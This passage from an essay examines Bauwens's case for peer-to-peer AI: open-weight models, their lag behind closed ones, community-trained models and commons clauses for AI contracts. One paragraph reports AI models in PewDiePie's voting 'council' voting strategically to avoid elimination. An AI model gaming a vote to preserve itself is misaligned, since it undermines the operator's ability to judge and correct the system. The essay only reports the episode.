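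Khattar and Kostakis would charge for heavy automated use and leave the text free, so that a school or a small translation project would pay nothing. This would recover the cost of the traffic without a dispute over who counts as commercial, but it would do little about a company that gets the text from somebody else's copy.

The hardest objection is that AI companies may owe their income more to computing power and engineering than to anyone's articles. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are in the best position to win the AI race because they own the cloud computers on which others build and run models. OpenAI and Anthropic needed partnerships with such companies to get enough computing power. *Political Economy of AI Capitalism*, a 2022 abstract on Bauwens's P2P Foundation wiki, adds the concentration of skilled staff. Anyone can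 download Wikipedia, so its text cannot explain why one AI company earns more than another.

Other people's work can still help explain why AI companies have anything to sell, even if it gives none of them an advantage over the others. Similarly, every aeroplane needs air to fly, but air gives no airline an advantage. A company can therefore capture value from other people's work even when that work is not its main advantage over its rivals.

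The objection is a bigger problem for any attempt to calculate what a company owes. An obvious method is to train one model with Wikipedia and another without it, and count the difference in quality as Wikipedia's contribution. But if Wikipedia and a medical charity's website explain kidney stones equally well, a model trained without one of them still learns the subject from the other, so the method calculates each site's contribution as zero. A model trained without either site can't answer the patient's question, which shows that together they supplied something valuable that the method missed. Splitting the credit equally between them would be reasonable, but it would be based on a judgment about fairness rather than a measurement.

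## What does Bauwens propose for AI, and is it happening?

Bauwens wants communities that produce commons to run their own AI models so that they do not have to depend on any AI company. He set out the idea in the essay on "Brahmin workers" on 5 February 2025, about two weeks after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1.

### The essay on "Brahmin workers"

Bauwens wrote that many people he talked to in technical circles had expected a single company to dominate the world through a superintelligent AI and end democracy. He no longer thought this was inevitable, because anyone could download DeepSeek's model, adapt it and run it cheaply. He called the release a "historical pivot to the era of 'Peer to Peer AI'". Communities that share designs worldwide and make things locally could now have AI tools that no single corporation controlled.

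The argument about class comes from the investor Venkatesh Rao, whom Bauwens quoted at length. Rao divides society into monarchs, oligarchs, technocrats and workers, and argues that open models give workers the expert knowledge that technocrats depend on for their power. Rao compared AI to the longbow, a fairly cheap weapon that let common soldiers threaten armoured knights. Rao could already just about afford a computer that runs a leading model, and expected that almost anyone could in ten years.

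Bauwens agreed and pointed to a historical precedent. Guilds once kept technical knowledge secret, until the humanists of the Enlightenment briefly opened it up. By his own account, the merchants who owned the new machines gained more from this than the public did. That precedent is discouraging for open AI, since large companies own most of the machines this time too.

The term "Brahmin workers" combines two Hindu castes, priests and workers. Bauwens borrowed the scheme behind it from the futurist Lawrence Taub, in which priests, warriors, merchants and workers dominate society in turn. Taub saw this sequence as progress, although Hindu tradition treats it as a decline. Bauwens hoped the next era would merge priests and workers, so that the people who make things would also have the Brahmins' learning and spiritual outlook. His present-day example was programmers who build cryptocurrency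 systems. They own their computers, but capitalist platforms often own the systems that put a value on their work.

Bauwens also saw a practical use for crypto in the plan. He credited it with letting people coordinate work and pay for commons without a state or a corporation, which would give peer producers the income they have always lacked. But he gave no example of a commons that supports its contributors this way, and in 2014 he and Kostakis had classed Bitcoin as a kind of capitalism. The case for communities running their own models does not depend on crypto and is stronger without it.

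Bauwens compared DeepSeek's release to the spread of the web after 1993. But given what businesses later did to the web, he said only that the outcome of the struggle was still undecided.

### What DeepSeek released, and who made it

Bauwens called DeepSeek "fully open source", which is wrong by the usual definition. Truthdig's *Toward a People's AI* cites the Open Source Initiative, whose definition requires an open-source AI system to come with its parameters, the code used to train and run it, and information about its training data. DeepSeek published its weights and the model's design, but kept the data and code private. A community that has the weights can run the model on its own computers and train it further, perhaps on its own repair manuals, but it cannot find out what the model was trained on or rebuild it from scratch. DeepSeek is typical in this. None of the sixteen notable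 open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the full account of training data that the definition requires.

George Anadiotis, a technology analyst and friend of Bauwens, replied to the essay in *Peer to Peer AI*. He was sympathetic, but pointed out that the model had been made by a close-knit team of employees at a commercial firm rather than by peers. He thought BLOOM came closest to a peer-produced model. More than 1,000 researchers from various countries had built it in the BigScience project, but he saw no sign that anyone was maintaining it or building similar models in the same way.

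Others have since released models with their data and code. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists such models, from BLOOM in 2022 to Olmo 3, which the research institute Ai2 released in November 2025. Mozilla also mentions a Swiss model that a public consortium trained on public supercomputers. These models are more open than DeepSeek, but they come mainly from institutes and companies with paid staff, so Anadiotis's point about peer production largely holds.

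Anadiotis also distinguished DeepSeek's model from its chatbot service. People who use the chatbot help the company improve it, just as OpenAI's users help OpenAI. Only people who run the model themselves avoid this, and that takes skill and suitable hardware. He saw no network effects in AI services so far, which makes them easier to leave than social media. He thought this might change if AI agents begin to interact with one another.

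DeepSeek's model is an incomplete commons by Bauwens's definition. People can share and alter it, but they do not govern the original or decide what goes into the next version. They also cannot fork the whole project, as dissatisfied peer producers can, because open weights give them only the finished product.

### Is DeepSeek another Red Hat?

Bauwens treated DeepSeek as an opportunity for commoners and did not ask whether it was netarchical. The comparison with Red Hat, which sold services around code it did not own, is therefore an inference from his theory.

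DeepSeek charges in a similar way to Red Hat. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) describes a model that the company released in September 2026 under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use. DeepSeek sells access to this model for $0.60 per million output tokens in off-peak hours, but any other firm may host it too, so DeepSeek cannot charge for exclusive possession. This is closer to the 2006 description of netarchists than OpenAI's closed models are. Other developers can also build on DeepSeek's model, and the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told interviewers that he wanted an ecosystem in which the industry directly uses its technologies.

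Unlike Red Hat, which mostly serviced software written by outside programmers, DeepSeek had its own employees train its model, with money from Liang's hedge fund. Outsiders wrote the texts the model learned from, but they did not cooperate with DeepSeek or with one another to make a model. "Partly netarchical" therefore fairly describes how DeepSeek distributes its models, but not how it makes them.

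Other companies give away less. According to *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026), companies that deploy Meta's open-weight model Muse Spark Open and earn more than $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta. The Chinese company Moonshot set a similar threshold for firms that sell access to its Kimi K3. These terms look rather like the reciprocity licence that Bauwens has recommended since 2014, with free use for small users and a charge for large commercial ones. But the money goes to the company that owns the model, and the terms don't require it to share any with a commons.

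### Where open-weight models stand in late 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models as the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well on a common index to when the open model's weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Maker | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
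| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

The gap grows until the next release. By 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 93 days behind, and Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Raschka noted that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The gap also depends on the task. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a gap of six to seven months on cybersecurity.

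A lag in months can mean a small or large difference in ability, depending on how fast the leading models improve. Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months from data on how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time a person would need. The task length that closed models could handle was doubling every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks longer by a factor of

2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

The best open model managed seven hours of work, while the best closed one managed about twelve. If the length of tasks closed models can handle doubled every 2.75 months instead, the same lag would leave closed models handling tasks three times as long as open models can.

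These figures support Bauwens on monopoly, since several companies publish models that trail the best public ones by only months. But his claim about the usefulness of open models was premature. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic rich.

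Nearly all the strongest open-weight models come from companies, and most of those are Chinese. Lambert wrote in October that without two new American releases, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one.

Rao's prediction about home computers has partly come true. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running the 816-billion-parameter model on two Apple desktop computers with about a terabyte of memory between them. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is too large for a single consumer machine, as 问舟 (2026) pointed out in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Its parameters take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, and 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte each. A cooperative could buy the two desktops or rent computing power from a firm that hosts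 open models. If it rents, a provider again handles its data, but the cooperative can move to another host and keep the same model.

Communities have less control over whether companies keep publishing model weights. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026, the first time it had done so for its Max line, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Three months later it withheld the weights of the successor, Qwen4-Max. Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that developers can use the model only through Alibaba's apps and paid service. But Alibaba promised smaller versions that people can download, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), a Bloomberg story. Meta likewise kept its strongest models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, closed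 the same week it published Muse Spark Open.

Governments can also interfere. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes a Chinese proposal that would require companies to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad, though open-source models would be approved automatically. It also describes an American order that keeps DeepSeek out of federal civilian procurement.

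People keep the weights they have already downloaded. A community could use them for years, and an old model that gives good instructions for repairing a pump will still give them when better models exist. Relying on an older model is a bigger problem for a cooperative that sells software in competition with firms using the newest closed models. Bauwens's warning about the web therefore applies to open weights too, though companies could regain control more simply, by no longer publishing their best models.

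### Could communities train their own?

Kostakis wants communities to control AI from the start. In December 2025, he and Tympas argued that small models trained for one purpose can match larger ones at that purpose and run locally on less energy. They wanted open models that outsiders can examine, public money for the projects that maintain them, democratic decisions about their use, and community ownership.

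Their best example is Te Hiku Media, a non-profit Māori broadcaster in Kaitaia, New Zealand. It wanted an AI model to help revive te reo, the Māori language. With the community's consent, it collected 310 hours of recordings from 2,500 people in ten days, then used open-source tools to train a model on processors it had bought at half price. No large company had much reason to make such a model, and the people who supplied the data had a say in its use.

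Te Hiku also wrote a licence to stop others from using the recordings against the community. The licence protects the speakers in a way the GPL would not, much as Bauwens had argued for indigenous knowledge in his exchange with Meretz. But openness, the first of the four conditions, can therefore conflict with the other three.

Kostakis and Tympas also gave a weaker example, the YouTuber PewDiePie, who set up a "council" of AI models that voted on one another's answers. When he told the models that he would eliminate those without votes, they began voting strategically to avoid this, and he solved the problem by switching to simpler models. The case shows that someone who controls a whole system can find a fault and fix it. Kostakis and Tympas also took it as proof that working AI does not need enormous computing power, which is true of running a model but not of training a leading one.

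The cost objection applies to training. Many reports put DeepSeek's cost at $5.6 million, which a large cooperative might raise. Truthdig explains that this covered only a small part of the development, and that the company has plausibly spent more than $500 million over its history. A cooperative with 100,000 members would need more than $5,000 from each to match that, and more money for the next model. The company's total spending overstates the cost of one model, but a community starting from nothing would also have to pay for staff and failed experiments.

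The objection refutes the idea that volunteers alone will match the leading companies, but it barely applies to Te Hiku's approach or to adapting weights that a company has already published. Public funding is a possible middle way, as the Swiss model shows, but a government that pays for a model may also want to decide what it is for.

### Writing the commons into contracts

Most organisations buy AI as a service, and open licences have always worked poorly for services. The GPL requires a company to share its changes to a program only if it distributes the program. A company that runs the altered program on its own computers and sells access over the internet does not distribute it, so it can keep the changes secret.

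The AI Commons Licence addresses this by setting terms for the service instead of the software. Its author is Em Lenartowicz, a researcher at CLEA, an interdisciplinary centre at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. When Bauwens published the guest article about it, he disclosed that he and Lenartowicz were colleagues. Despite its name, the licence is a set of clauses that people can insert into ordinary contracts for AI. Lenartowicz sorts the clauses into six kinds, and a project can use one or several.

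| Commitment | What a contract might require |
|---|---|
| Value | A fixed share of the gains from automation for those who create them or bear the costs |
| Transparency | Test summaries, records of changes and reports of incidents |
| Sustainability | Comparable figures for energy use and emissions |
| Access | Reserved capacity or capped prices for public-interest users |
| Reciprocity | Payments to maintain the shared resources that the service uses |
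| Governance | A named body with the power to pause the system or demand changes |

One of Lenartowicz's examples is a consultancy that automates much of the software work of a European infrastructure provider. The contract sets a baseline from past costs, defines what counts as a saving, and puts a fixed share of the documented savings into a fund for affected staff at both organisations. Staff representatives help run the fund. If the work used to cost €40 million a year and now cost €15 million, a 10% share would put €2.5 million a year into the fund.

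The terms are meant to apply to both suppliers and buyers along the supply chain. In this case, the consultancy might need usage records from its AI model supplier, so it would make providing them a condition of purchase. If the infrastructure provider later resold the automated system, the buyer would take over the duty to share savings. Copyleft is similar, but it binds only those who receive the code, while these clauses can also bind suppliers.

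Getting anyone to sign the contract is difficult. Programmers could impose the GPL because they owned the copyright in their code. The staff who lose work to automation, or the volunteers whose articles trained the model, are usually not parties to the contract and have nothing to withhold. A rival consultancy can offer the same automation without the fund and charge less. Public bodies and large buyers could insist on the clauses, so the scheme depends on customers who have bargaining power and care about the commons.

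Bauwens and Kostakis were both on the project's fifteen-member working group, which suggests that Bauwens's support went beyond republishing an article. In November 2026 the framework moved from the university to an initiative called AI Commons, where it is now called Deployment Commitments. CLEA's *AI Commons Commitments (AICC), a licence framework for AI deployments* records a series of papers, a draft standard and a presentation at a United Nations forum in Geneva. Lenartowicz had asked for a few live projects to test the clauses, but the record names no project, company or public body that has adopted them.
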